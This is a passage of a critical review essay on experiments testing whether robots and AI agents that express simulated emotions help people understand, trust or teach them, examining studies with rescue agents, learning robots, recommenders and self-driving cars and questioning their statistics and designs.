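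The second experiment had 34 participants and two more robot-like agents, a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases and an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table. Each participant saw clips from early, middle and late in the learning of each task, and answered an open question about each theme after every clip, which gave 816 responses. Participants rated all four themes as relevant, and more so as the learning went on.

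That confirms that the themes make sense to people, but it provides little evidence about emotion, because the questionnaire covered goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, but not feelings. The best evidence that people rarely think of a learning agent's feelings is still the first experiment, which had nine participants. Its result is still fairly informative, because the character looked human-like and being asked about its brain encouraged people to treat it as a mind.

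An emotion could still be useful if it conveyed something about the themes people do care about. Hilpert and colleagues did not test this, but the theories of simulated emotion suggest what an emotion might convey.

| Theme | Example from an observer | What an emotion could convey | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | "avoid breaking any furniture" | Distress after breaking a vase would show that this counts as a bad result | What the robot is trying to achieve overall |
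| Knowledge | "he memorized it" | Fear near a vase would suggest that the robot has learned to expect trouble there | Where the robot expects other vases to be |
| Decision making | "mostly moves at random" | Hope before a move would suggest that the robot chose it for its expected result | Which alternatives it rejected |
| Learning mechanisms | "It learns through trial and error" | Strong joy or distress would show that results still differ from predictions | How the robot uses the difference |

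Goals look the most promising to me of the four on one count only: people invent them.

One participant in the first experiment thought the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety. If the character had looked untroubled whenever it passed close to a hole, the participant might have dropped that idea.

Emotional expression could worsen people's misunderstanding of how a robot makes decisions. Participants in the second experiment made 90 statements about decisions based on expected outcomes, and some described planning, such as "Calculating the right path where the dirt is". But the cleaning robot used Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action and doesn't simulate what will happen next. In Broekens's theory, hope and fear require such a simulation, so this robot would have neither. Giving it a fearful expression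 anyway would encourage people to believe that it plans ahead.

People may also need less help judging a robot's progress than one would expect. Participants' estimates of how much of the task the robot had learned closely followed its actual performance. To be useful, an emotional signal would therefore have to convey something other than how well the robot is doing.

### Whether people see the emotion that designers intended

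An expression can convey any of this only if people recognise it. In *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested this with Nikola, an android with 35 air-powered actuators in its head. They programmed expressions for 22 emotions beyond the basic six, such as relief, confusion and shame, and showed silent clips of them to 120 people in Japan and 120 in Germany. At least one group rated the intended emotion significantly higher than the average of the other emotions for 17 of the 22 expressions, and both groups did so for 13.

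This standard is lenient because a relieved face passes if its rating for relief is higher than its average rating for some twenty other emotions, most of which nobody would confuse with relief. Only the expressions for appal, sleepiness and suspicion received their highest rating for the intended emotion in both groups. Both groups rated the relieved face highest for amusement. Japanese raters gave the confused face its highest rating for hatred, and German raters for suspicion.

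Diel and colleagues point out that most of the misread expressions still had the right general tone, since relief and amusement are both pleasant. The right tone may be enough for a receptionist robot, but it isn't enough for a rescue robot whose relief is supposed to tell its partner that it had doubted they would succeed. If the partner sees amusement instead, she learns nothing about the doubt and may wonder what amused the robot. It would be worse if a robot looked hostile when it was meant to look confused.

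The people who rated Nikola's expressions saw only its face, and other studies suggest that more cues help. Yagi, Nakata and colleagues (2021), in *Can an android's posture and movement discriminate against the ambiguous emotion perceived*, found that people read an android's ambiguous face more clearly when the android also moved its body. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* cites earlier work in which people recognised robot expressions more accurately when the expressions fitted the emotional context. But context can also raise recognition scores by letting people guess the emotion from the situation. If a partner has to see the cracked ceiling to know that the robot is afraid, the robot's expression may add little to what the ceiling already shows.

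### Robots without faces

Most working robots have no face, so designers must use movement, light and sound to express emotion. Corte Vargas (2024), in *Designing Emotionally Expressive Behaviors for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, filmed a small wheeled robot, the mBot, in 512 combinations of movement, light and sound and collected several ratings of each video. He then tried to predict the ratings of new videos from the robot's settings. His best model explained about 43% of the variation in how aroused, or energetic, the robot seemed, mainly from its speed. How pleasant its state seemed (13%) and how much joy (12%), fear (14%) or anger (14%) people saw were much harder to predict, and he could not predict disgust at all.

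When a robot expresses its temporal-difference error, joy and distress differ in whether the error is positive or negative, which a faceless robot seems poorly equipped to show. It could more easily show the size of the error, which is all the Insight signal requires. Speed would be an awkward way to show size, though, because a robot usually needs to control its speed for other reasons.

Koppers (2025), in *Optimizing Multimodal Emotion Expression for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, started with the most promising of these videos and adjusted the settings by hand to make four emotions clearer. He then asked 47 people to choose among twelve labels, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

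| Intended emotion | Correct with sound (20 people) | Correct without sound (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 50% | 25.9% |
| Fear | 25% | 7.4% |
| Sadness | 25% | 18.5% |
| Joy | 20% | 14.8% |

Even after this tuning, at least half of the viewers chose the wrong label for each emotion. Without sound, some described the fearful robot as joyful and the joyful one as panicked. Sound seems to help with anger and fear, but the groups are small. The differences are significant only because Koppers used a one-sided test, which leaves out the possibility that sound makes recognition worse.

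People read a robot's emotion better when they can see what it is about. In *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*, the robot MogiRobi expressed emotions through behaviour modelled on dogs. People generally recognised its happiness, fear and guilt. They also played more with the ball it had shown happiness towards, so they had connected the emotion to an object and acted on it. This is closer to the purpose of an explanation than choosing the right label from a list.

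*Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) tested Reachy Mini, a robot with few moving parts, and found that its expressions changed how warm and sociable it seemed even to people who did not identify the intended emotion. A researcher who measured only warmth could therefore conclude that the expressions worked even if people could not reliably tell from them what state the robot was in.

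### Faces that contradict the message

A robot's face can also conflict with what the robot is telling people. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people online a picture of the Canbot U03, which has one screen for a face and another on its chest. The face looked confused, and the researchers asked whether people would trust that the robot was telling the truth about its age. Sixty percent called it untrustworthy and 38% were unsure. Fifty percent of the same people had said they would trust the unmodified robot, though that question was about trust more generally.

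Pinney and colleagues conclude that a robot's face and its chest screen should match. Their data don't isolate the effect of a mismatch, because nobody saw the same claim about age with a confident face, and the two questions about trust differed. People also had no way to find out whether the robot was right. If a robot looks confused because its software is unsure of the answer, a person who hesitates has read the face correctly, and matching the face to a confident message would remove the warning.

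## Experiments that add emotion words to explanations

The most direct test of whether emotion improves an explanation is Sunwei Wang's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Wang added emotional phrases and faces to a software agent's messages in a simulated rescue. People liked the emotional agent much more and saw it as more alive and human. But the experiment was too small to show whether they trusted it more, and it didn't measure whether they understood it better.

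### A five-minute search for eight victims

Sixty-two people played a computer game in which they and the agent had five minutes and five seconds to search fourteen rooms for eight injured victims and carry them to a drop zone. Players earned six points for each critically injured victim and three for each mildly injured one, up to a maximum of 36. The agent reported what it was doing and asked for decisions, and the player could send messages back. For about half of the players, each of the agent's messages ended in a phrase such as "I am concerned!" and came with a matching robot face. The others received the same messages without the emotion. Afterwards, everyone rated the agent on an eight-statement trust scale and on the Godspeed scales for likeability, anthropomorphism and animacy.

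Wang adapted the game from *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), which used it to test explanations without emotion on 72 people. The robot in that study either stayed silent, reported its actions, reported its actions and gave its reasons, or adapted how much it said to the situation. People generally trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and they relied on it more when it gave reasons. Verhagen and colleagues also adopted a test of understanding in which the game freezes at random moments, the player answers questions about the robot, and researchers check the answers against what the robot is really doing.

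Wang did not use this test. The original plan included questionnaires on how understandable the agent was and how satisfying its explanations were, but Wang dropped both after five pilot participants found the questionnaires too long. Reviewers also considered these two less relevant to the research question, even though the study was about explanations. They would have measured only how well people thought they understood the agent.

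### From emotion as reason to emotion as tag

Wang's first draft of the messages used emotion as a reason, and the final version used it as a tag.

| Stage | Plain message | Emotional message | Role of the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Asks for help "because I cannot carry it alone" | Asks for help "because I am scared that I cannot carry him just by myself" | Part of the reason |
| Second draft | Same as above | "because I cannot carry it alone. I am scared!" | Tag on a complete reason |
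| Final version | Reports a victim and asks whether to rescue or continue | The same, followed by "I am concerned!" | Tag on a message that gives no reason |

Colleagues who read the first draft prompted the change because they wanted the emotion to be separate from the explanation and easier to read. The change also made the comparison fairer, because one of the early emotional messages included the fact that the agent might not reach a victim in time, which the plain message lacked. But it also means the experiment doesn't test emotion as a reason.

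The final script has seven types of message, and only two give a reason. In one, the agent says it is moving to an area because that is the closest unexplored one. In the other, it says it will search everywhere again because the mission is not complete. The remaining five report an event or ask for a decision, so Wang mostly added emotion to status updates.

Each type of message also has a fixed emotion. The agent expresses the same concern whenever it finds an obstacle or a victim, and relief whenever it picks someone up. A player who has read "found a victim" therefore learns nothing more from "I am concerned!" A more informative agent could have expressed concern only for critically injured victims, or more fear as time ran out. With Wang's script, even a good test of understanding would probably have shown little difference between the groups.

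Wang settled on the faces through a discussion with three friends and relatives, none of whom had a background in AI. They looked at nine cartoon-like robot faces from an image generator. Wang had already rejected a more human-looking set as unsettling. The three disagreed about some of the expressions. They tended to see orange eyes as happy or energetic and blue eyes as peaceful or sad, although Wang had not chosen the colours to convey this. An earlier attempt to mark the plain messages with a neutral emoji failed because the people who reviewed it thought it looked negative.

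In the main experiment, the phrases and the faces appeared together, so we can't tell how much of any effect came from the words.

### What changed when the agent expressed emotion

The table gives Wang's averages, ordered by the size of the difference. The fourth column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation (how much individual players varied), so that the measures can be compared.

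| Measure | With emotion | Without emotion | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 1.0 | < 0.01 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.72 | 2.93 | 0.8 | < 0.01 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 3.44 | 2.63 | 0.8 | < 0.01 |
| Messages sent by the player | 15.09 | 12.07 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| Team performance | 70.7 | 57.3 | 0.5 | 0.086 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.93 | 3.65 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

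The first three differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the consent form may have exaggerated them. It told people that the AI would portray emotions such as happiness and sadness but did not possess them. Everyone signed the form before Wang assigned them to a group, so players in the plain group had been led to expect an agent that showed emotion, and theirs showed none. Some of them may have rated it lower for that reason.

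The trust result is inconclusive rather than evidence that emotion makes no difference. Trust was 0.28 points higher with emotion, and the standard deviation was about 0.69, so the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. If the true effect were this large, an experiment with 31 people in each group would reach p < 0.05 only about a third of the time. Wang would have needed nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.63 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one.

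The thesis concludes that people tend to find emotional agents "more trustworthy and likable", but the data support only "likable". Wang didn't design the agent to make mistakes, so even a higher trust score would not have shown that people trusted it when they should have.

Performance is the percentage of the 36 points that the team earned, plus a bonus for finishing early. Wang found that performance rose by 4.2 points for each message the player sent. Players with the emotional agent sent three more messages on average, which at this rate would account for nearly all of the 13-point gap in performance. Wang infers that emotion encouraged people to communicate and that communication improved the teamwork.

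That is possible, but the number of messages partly reflects how much work the team did. The agent asked for a decision at every obstacle and victim, so a team that found victims quickly had more questions to answer. Wang also points out that the agent did more tasks when it received more instructions. A skilled player would therefore send more messages and score more points with either version of the agent.

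The emotional group may have had better players, because Wang did not assign people at random. Participants came from Wang's social connections and student networks. They reported their gender, age, education and gaming experience, and Wang then assigned each person to a group, trying to keep the groups balanced. The groups did not differ significantly on these four characteristics, but an experimenter who assigns people by hand can unintentionally put more cooperative or more capable people in one group. The measure of gaming experience was also poor. Several people who said they played a few times a year turned out to have played daily in the past. A few former gamers could have substantially affected performance and messages, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of a full standard deviation in likeability.

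### Why the regression does not show that seeming human lowers trust

In Wang's thesis, people who saw the agent as more human generally trusted it more. On its own, anthropomorphism had a positive correlation with trust of at least 0.5. Yet Wang writes in the abstract that "an increase in anthropomorphism is associated with a decrease in trust", which would matter a great deal to designers because adding emotion also made the agent seem more human.

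The negative sign appears only when Wang predicts trust from three ratings at once:

trust = 1.94 + 0.433 × animacy + 0.291 × likeability − 0.240 × anthropomorphism

Each coefficient in this equation estimates what happens when one rating changes and the other two stay the same. The −0.240 therefore describes the difference between players who found the agent equally alive and equally likeable but differed in how human they found it. There were few such players, because the three ratings rose and fell together. The animacy and anthropomorphism scales also overlap, so it is unclear what the rest of the anthropomorphism score measures once the equation has accounted for how alive the agent seemed.

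If one player rates the agent a point higher than another player does on all three scales, the equation predicts that the first player's trust will be 0.433 + 0.291 − 0.240 = 0.48 points higher. Wang's two groups differed by 0.79 points for animacy, 0.75 for likeability and 0.81 for anthropomorphism. For these differences, the equation predicts about 0.37 points more trust in the emotional agent. Leaving out anthropomorphism would reduce the share of the variation in trust that the equation explains only from about 45% to 40%.

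Some people may still trust a machine less because it seems human. One participant wrote that the agent was a tool, that tools should not have emotions, and that a more human agent was therefore less trustworthy. Wang also suggests the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel when something looks almost human, as a possible reason. A regression on ratings that the same people gave at the same time can't separate cause from effect, so to test either idea, an experimenter would have to make the agent seem more human without making it more likeable, and then measure trust.

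### Soothing words from a self-driving car

Very few other experiments add an agent's own emotion to its explanations while keeping the facts the same. The main one is the three-month trial of Kaptein's health app with children. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes experiments on explanations by rescue and firefighting agents, but they vary the agents' reasons, autonomy and dependence on people rather than their emotions. Verhagen was one of Wang's supervisors, so even researchers at Delft seem not to have pursued the question after Wang's work.

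More experiments use wording that responds to the *listener's* feelings. "I am scared!" describes the robot's state, whereas "Don't worry, you're safe" is meant to change the listener's. Such reassurance can't reveal much about a robot's reasons, but it could still help, because people's emotions affect how well they take in an explanation. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (Schütze, Richter and Wrede, 2025) cites evidence that emotions can impair understanding, and proposes systems that adapt their explanations to the user's emotional state. On this view, a robot that expresses fear might make its explanation harder to understand by frightening the listener.

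Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, ran the experiment most similar to Wang's. They showed 270 people simulated videos, 15 to 25 seconds long, of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. Each person saw one of these situations three times. In one version the car only announced its status or decision, in another it also gave a neutral reason, and in the third it gave the same reason with soothing, empathic words added. Unlike Wang's experiment, this one included a condition without an explanation.

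On five-point scales, the neutral explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points compared with no explanation, and the soothing one lowered it by 0.34. Both also raised trust. But the soothing words added little to the neutral explanation, significantly improving only positive emotional experience, by 0.18 points (p = 0.032). The two versions did not differ significantly in perceived risk (p = 0.387), and Jin and colleagues do not report that the soothing version produced more trust. Explanation style had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the explanation (p = 0.761) or on willingness to use the car (p = 0.279).

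The abstract nevertheless says that affective explanations outperformed the other styles "across multiple dimensions". This is true compared with giving no explanation, but a plain reason provided most of the benefit.

The analysis may have missed a small advantage because it treats the 810 sets of ratings as coming from 810 different people. Each person rated all three styles, and comparing each person's own ratings would usually make a difference between styles easier to detect. A more basic limitation is that the participants were not in the car. Feeling less at risk is good for a passenger only if the car is driving safely, and the experiment did not include a car that was driving badly.

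### Empathy and romance in recommendations

People can dislike emotional wording when they discuss it and still rate it no worse than plain wording. *Does Tone Matter?* (Vredenborg, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2026) reports both reactions to explanations from a public transport app. The researchers first showed explanations in several tones to focus groups totalling 15 people. All the groups rejected the empathic tone, saying that an app cannot know how a traveller feels and shouldn't act as if it does. One participant found it annoying because "it's just my phone". Another said the same words would be fine from a person with a smile.

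Vredenborg and colleagues then had 150 other people read about a traveller whose journey had been disrupted, along with an explanation of the new route. The explanation gave the same facts in a neutral, authoritative, humorous or empathic tone. Unusually, the researchers had checked beforehand, with 32 further people, that readers recognised each tone. Satisfaction averaged 5.31 out of 7 for the empathic version, 5.26 for the neutral one and 4.24 for the humorous one. All of the significant differences between tones involved humour. Empathy did not significantly raise trust, and tone had no significant effect on transparency, the rating closest to perceived understanding.

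The focus groups may have been harsher because they saw the tones side by side, which draws attention to the wording, while each person in the experiment saw only one tone. The experiment also had fewer than 40 people per tone, so it could have missed a modest benefit of empathy, just as Wang's could have missed a modest benefit for trust.

Urgency also seemed to matter. When the traveller had plenty of time, satisfaction averaged 5.57 for the empathic explanation and 5.41 for the neutral one. When the traveller was in a hurry, the averages were 5.05 and 5.10, respectively. This pattern fits the focus groups' preference for short, practical messages under pressure, but it is only suggestive, because the test for whether the effect of tone depended on urgency was far from significant (p = 0.696).

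*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) tested whether an explanation's tone affects people's judgements, not just their ratings of the explanation. Participants made the same judgement three times: with no explanation, with a neutral one, and with one in an assigned tone. In the first of three experiments, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch fictional films. One tone, "romantic", was passionate and emotionally rich. Tone had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.18), but the romantic tone tended to put older people off (a correlation of −0.31 with age). Some participants said it felt unnatural for an AI, which supposedly has no emotions, to promote a film.

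The other two experiments did not include the romantic tone, so they provide less evidence about emotion. In one, tone shifted the opinions of 338 people on controversial topics, and humour had a different effect from the neutral, formal and authoritative tones. Tone did not change how much they thought they knew about the topics. In the other, 215 people estimated whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Tone had no overall effect on how much they changed their estimates (p = 0.95), but it affected their confidence.

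These materials show how hard it is to change only the tone of an explanation. In one neutral explanation, a 51-year-old defendant had a low risk of reoffending. In the humorous version, the same person was "more into knitting than committing crimes", which is an invented detail and arguably a stronger claim. Emotional wording can easily change the content too. "I'm terrified he won't make it" suggests worse odds than "he may not make it", even if the writer meant to change only the feeling.

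The most favourable evidence for emotional wording comes from earlier work by Okoso's group. According to Vredenborg and colleagues, explanations of recommendations written in a romantic tone scored higher for perceived transparency and trust in one study. A follow-up, *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2025), had 470 people judge explanations in six tones for films, hotels and household products, and another 103 use a personalised hotel recommender. The effects of tone depended on the product and on the user's age and personality. If a romantic tone makes a recommendation seem more transparent without adding a fact, it raises perceived understanding but probably doesn't improve how well users do when their understanding is tested.

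### Warm chatbots and expressive voices

Experiments with language models have varied warmth in a similar way, although usually in answers or advice rather than in explanations of the model's own behaviour. Warm wording reliably makes a model seem warm. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the warmest wording raised ratings of the model's warmth by 2.83 points over the least warm, but raised ratings of its competence by only 0.40. A robot that sounds worried or kind might likewise gain much more moral trust than capacity trust.

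The effects on behaviour are smaller and less consistent. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with the help of an AI assistant, and a warm style did not detectably change how much they relied on it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that warmth did not affect people's overall accuracy or whether they checked a chatbot's answers. But people agreed with the warm chatbot more when its answer was wrong, and only seven mentioned its warmth in their comments. Agreement also rose when the answer was right, though not significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that warmth increases agreement only with wrong answers. If warmth increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, that would still be a problem for calibrated trust.

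A robot can also express emotion through its voice without changing its words. *EmojiVoice* (2025) tested a speech system that changes its expression during a conversation according to chosen emojis. People heard a robot helper speak in this expressive voice, in a voice that was pleasant throughout, and in a flat voice. They knew that researchers were controlling the robot. Both the expressive and the pleasant voice made a better social impression than the flat one, but people significantly preferred the pleasant voice to the expressive one.

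If the researchers had compared only the expressive and flat voices, they might have credited emotional expression with a benefit that a pleasant voice alone can provide. Participants agreed that the flat voice sounded "tired", much as Wang's reviewers had found the neutral emoji negative. An emotional robot can therefore get better results because the supposedly neutral robot seems gloomy. A fairer test of emotional speech would use a comparison voice that people find equally pleasant, then ask them what the robot is about to do.

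## Experiments with learning robots that show how learning is going

Wang's agent said "I am concerned!" about every victim, regardless of condition. A robot that learns by trial and error can vary its expression more usefully, because it computes a temporal-difference error after each action and can adjust its expression to match. Researchers in Italy and the Netherlands have built such robots and asked people to teach them or watch them learn. If a teacher's feedback serves as the robot's reward, a teacher who misreads the robot can also make it learn worse.

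### An iCub that hesitates, looks and smiles

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) had 23 people teach iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to point at balls in an order the researchers had chosen beforehand. People gave continuous feedback with a joystick, from −100 to +100. Everyone taught the robot in two sessions, and in one of them, the mechanical session, the robot only pointed.

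In the expressive session, the researchers added three cues. The robot looked at a ball before pointing at it, which showed what it was about to do. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand around in midair as if thinking. Its face showed how satisfied it was with the result, based on the temporal-difference error.

In the mechanical session, people started giving feedback, on average, about halfway through the pointing movement. In the expressive session, they started while the robot was still only looking, so they were already judging its choice when the arm started to point. They also rated the expressive robot higher for animacy (p < 0.0001), anthropomorphism (p = 0.0001) and likeability (p = 0.037), and thought it was more capable of joy and pleasure.

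The robot's face can't easily explain the earlier feedback, because it reacted to the effects of an action, which was too late. Matarese and Sciutti write that the gaze "was enough to understand the robot's intentions". A blank-faced robot that looked where it was going to point might well have received the same early feedback. Any of the three cues could have raised the questionnaire scores, and the researchers do not report which session came first. They also did not test what the teachers understood about the robot's learning, and a teacher could see which ball the robot was about to choose without knowing whether it was guessing.

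While the robot's hand hovered in hesitation, people pushed the joystick towards negative, strongly before wrong choices and slightly even before right ones. Matarese and Sciutti suspect that people thought the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. A robot that treated this feedback as reward would be punished slightly for hesitating before a right choice.

The longer journal version, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021), concludes that the expressive behaviour helped teachers understand the learning process. It also reports that facial expressions, the cue that most resembles an emotion, revealed the robot's internal state less well than movement did, though the hesitant movements sometimes led people to misinterpret the action.

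### Teaching a robot three colours

The largest experiment in which people taught an emotionally expressive robot comes from Delft and had 61 participants. Lycklama à Nijeholt (2023) describes it at length in a master's thesis on whether a robot learns better from people if it expresses emotions about its progress. *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) is a conference paper on the same experiment.

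Each person taught a Nao robot to show red, green and blue. The robot asked for a colour, lit up its eyes and asked whether it had got the colour right. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the robot:

| Version | People | After a result | Before the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 20 | A neutral phrase such as "Okay" | No emotion |
| Emotion | 20 | Joy ("Hooray") or distress ("How unfortunate") | Hope ("I am looking forward to this") or fear ("This is a bit scary for me") |
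| Emotion with its cause | 21 | Same as above | Same as above, plus the colour that the hope or fear was about |

The robot accompanied its emotions with body poses. As in Broekens's theory, joy and distress followed the latest temporal-difference error, while hope and fear followed a predicted one. The robot expressed an emotion only if the error was above 0.2 or below −0.2. The software corrected half of each error, so if the robot repeated the same success, an initial error of 1 would fall to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. The robot would therefore express joy three times and then stop.

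The version of the robot did not significantly affect how many attempts the robot needed, which colours people asked for, or whether they switched colours after a failure. It also had no significant effect on likeability (p = 0.24), anthropomorphism (p = 0.22) or perceived intelligence (p = 0.97). After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one (3.69 against 3.24 out of 5). The overall difference in animacy was not quite significant (p = 0.052), with average ratings of 2.89 without emotion, 3.27 with it and 3.22 when the robot also gave the cause.

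Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that for simple tasks such expressions "do not help nor hurt", but their experiment was too small to support this. With about 20 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one, helpful or harmful, is still possible.

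The task also gave emotion little opportunity to help. To keep speech-recognition errors from affecting learning, Lycklama à Nijeholt had the program reward the correct colour automatically, regardless of what speech it detected. The teacher could influence learning only by choosing the order of the colours. Even a teacher who understood the robot perfectly could do little except avoid colours it already knew, and the teacher could easily keep track of those without the robot expressing emotion.

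The experiment did not test understanding either. One questionnaire included scales for perspicuity (roughly, how clear the robot was) and dependability (how predictable and secure it seemed). These would have come closest to measuring perceived understanding and trust, but Lycklama à Nijeholt discarded both because the answers were too inconsistent, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.29 and 0.49.

The best evidence about understanding comes from two remarks participants made after the experiment. Everyone who had taught an emotional robot could name the emotions it expressed, which isn't surprising given that it said things like "This is a bit scary for me". Two people also suggested what the fear meant. One had noticed that the robot seemed to struggle with the colour it feared, which is roughly right. The other thought it feared colours with negative associations, because the only colour it had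 feared was red. Both had recognised the emotion, and the robot had told them which colour it was about, but only the first had a useful idea of why it was afraid.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens propose that a better task should be too complex for the teacher to follow easily, the robot should have some autonomy, and the robot's emotion should show the teacher how to influence it. The third requirement seems the most important. They ask what a teacher should do if a robot fears blue, and whether the answer is not to teach it blue. They suggest counting how often the teacher steps in constructively, such as by stopping a robot that looks hopeful about a mistaken plan.

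These requirements are sensible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and they still need to be tested by adding emotion to a task that meets them. The iCub experiment suggests that task complexity matters less than the other two requirements. Its task was also simple, but the robot's gaze changed people's behaviour because it gave them information they could act on immediately.

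### When a smile looks like thanks

A person teaching a robot may take its expression as a response to them rather than a sign of how its learning is going. Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues report in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* that people interpreted the iCub robot's facial expressions as reactions to their feedback, although the expressions also depended on how the learning was going.

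That is an easy mistake to make, because the teacher's feedback was the robot's reward. When a robot expects nothing and receives praise, the praise produces a positive error and a smile. The two interpretations only come apart once the robot has learned to predict what the teacher will do. Suppose a teacher rates each attempt from −3 to +3, and the error is simply the rating minus the rating the robot predicted:

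| Teacher's rating | Robot's prediction | Error | If the face follows the rating | If the face follows the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | +3 | Joy | Joy |
| +3 | +3 | 0 | Joy | No emotion |
| +1 | +3 | −2 | Joy | Distress |
| −1 | −3 | +2 | Sadness | Joy |

If a teacher thinks the face in the last column is responding to her, the robot will seem indifferent to high praise, upset by mild praise and pleased by mild criticism. She may then give higher ratings to cheer it up, which would teach it that poor attempts are good.

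The problem could get worse in the kind of robot that Broekens and Chetouani envisage, which also learns from its owner's emotional reactions. They suggest that the robot should treat encouragement as a sign to continue with its plan. If the owner mistakes the robot's distress for hurt feelings and comforts it, the robot might continue with a plan that its software had just rated lower.

A social response can still be useful. Broekens and Chetouani note that a person who gets angry at a robot may expect it to look guilty, to show that it has taken in the criticism. A teacher needs to know both that the robot received her feedback and what it has learned, and a single facial expression can't show both well.

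Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore separated the two. In their experiment, 28 people each chose a secret code of two coloured balls, as in the board game Mastermind, and rated a humanoid robot's guesses from −3 to +3. For half of them, the robot showed only joy or sadness in response to the rating. For the other half, it also showed hope or fear as it pointed at a ball, with fast, decisive movements for hope and indecisive ones for fear.

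In this design, the robot expresses hope when its estimate of an action's value has nearly stopped changing. A robot that has mastered the task therefore looks confident, whereas it would look blank if its expressions followed the error directly. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the estimate is high or low, so a robot that tried an action while exploring would point at the ball hopefully even if it had firmly learned that the action was bad.

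The extra emotions produced no statistically significant improvement:

| Measure | Joy and sadness only | With hope and fear added | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had learned from their rating | About half | About three quarters | 0.18 |
| Thought it understood what to do next | 64% | 78% | 0.65 |
| How well it met expectations (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Average rating they gave it (−3 to +3) | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

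All four differences favour the more expressive robot, which is mildly encouraging in such a small experiment. But the first three are differences in what people believed about the robot, and Angelopoulos and colleagues didn't check those beliefs against what it had learned. Every participant taught a robot that expressed emotion, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of expression is better than none.

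The researchers predicted that people would empathise more with the second robot and rate it more generously, and they call this hypothesis "confirmed" at p = 0.07. Even if the difference is real, ratings raised out of sympathy would give the robot less information to learn from. Perhaps the second robot guessed better, in which case empathy does not explain its higher ratings.

People also respond to a robot's expressive behaviour when it isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some experiments, the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness made it appear to adapt. Teachers still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for it. So when an expressive robot changes how people teach, we can't conclude that they understand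 how it learns.

### Inner speech instead of a face

A robot could avoid some of this ambiguity by talking to itself aloud, which researchers call *inner speech* by analogy with the silent kind in people. *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, by Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues, compared inner speech with facial emotion. Over a video link, 108 people watched a Furhat, a robot with a face projected onto its head, learn to move two cubes between three pillars into an arrangement they had chosen. The reward came from the puzzle, so the robot had no praise or criticism from the viewer to react to. This left little room to confuse a report on learning with social feedback, but it also means the experiment didn't measure how often teachers confuse the two.

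One group heard the robot's inner speech, a second saw its facial expressions, and a third got a hybrid with faces for most small errors and speech for larger ones. All three types of expression followed the temporal-difference error. The researchers asked people to press a stop button when they thought the robot had learned the best route. This is a better measure than most in this field because the researchers could compare when people pressed the button with when the robot's learned values had settled.

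People who heard inner speech pressed the button earlier than people who saw faces (p = 0.046). Angelopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that inner speech is more transparent. But pressing earlier is only better if the robot has finished learning, and the gap between the button press and the end of learning did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in press times is also barely significant, and would not be significant after correcting for the three possible comparisons between groups. Inner speech may have made people confident sooner without making their judgement more accurate.

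The script gives some reason to suspect this. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing the arrangement, so its first success produces a large positive error, and it says "Excellent" or "I am doing great". As it masters the task, the errors shrink, and its comments change to "I am getting better" and finally to "I am learning in baby steps". The robot therefore sounds most enthusiastic when it has just stumbled on a solution, and less so as it learns the solution well. The comments track the error, but a listener would naturally take "I am doing great" to mean that the robot had nearly finished.

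The negative comments have a similar problem. The robot loses 0.001 points with every move. If its values start at zero, an ordinary early move, even a good first one, produces an error of −0.001, which the script translates as "This is not good" or as a moderately disgusted or sad face.

The experiment compares emotional words with emotional faces, so it does not really test emotion against plain information. "WOW, exploring is good for me" is an emotional remark, and the researchers describe part of the inner speech as emotional feedback. The words also have the advantage of mentioning learning.

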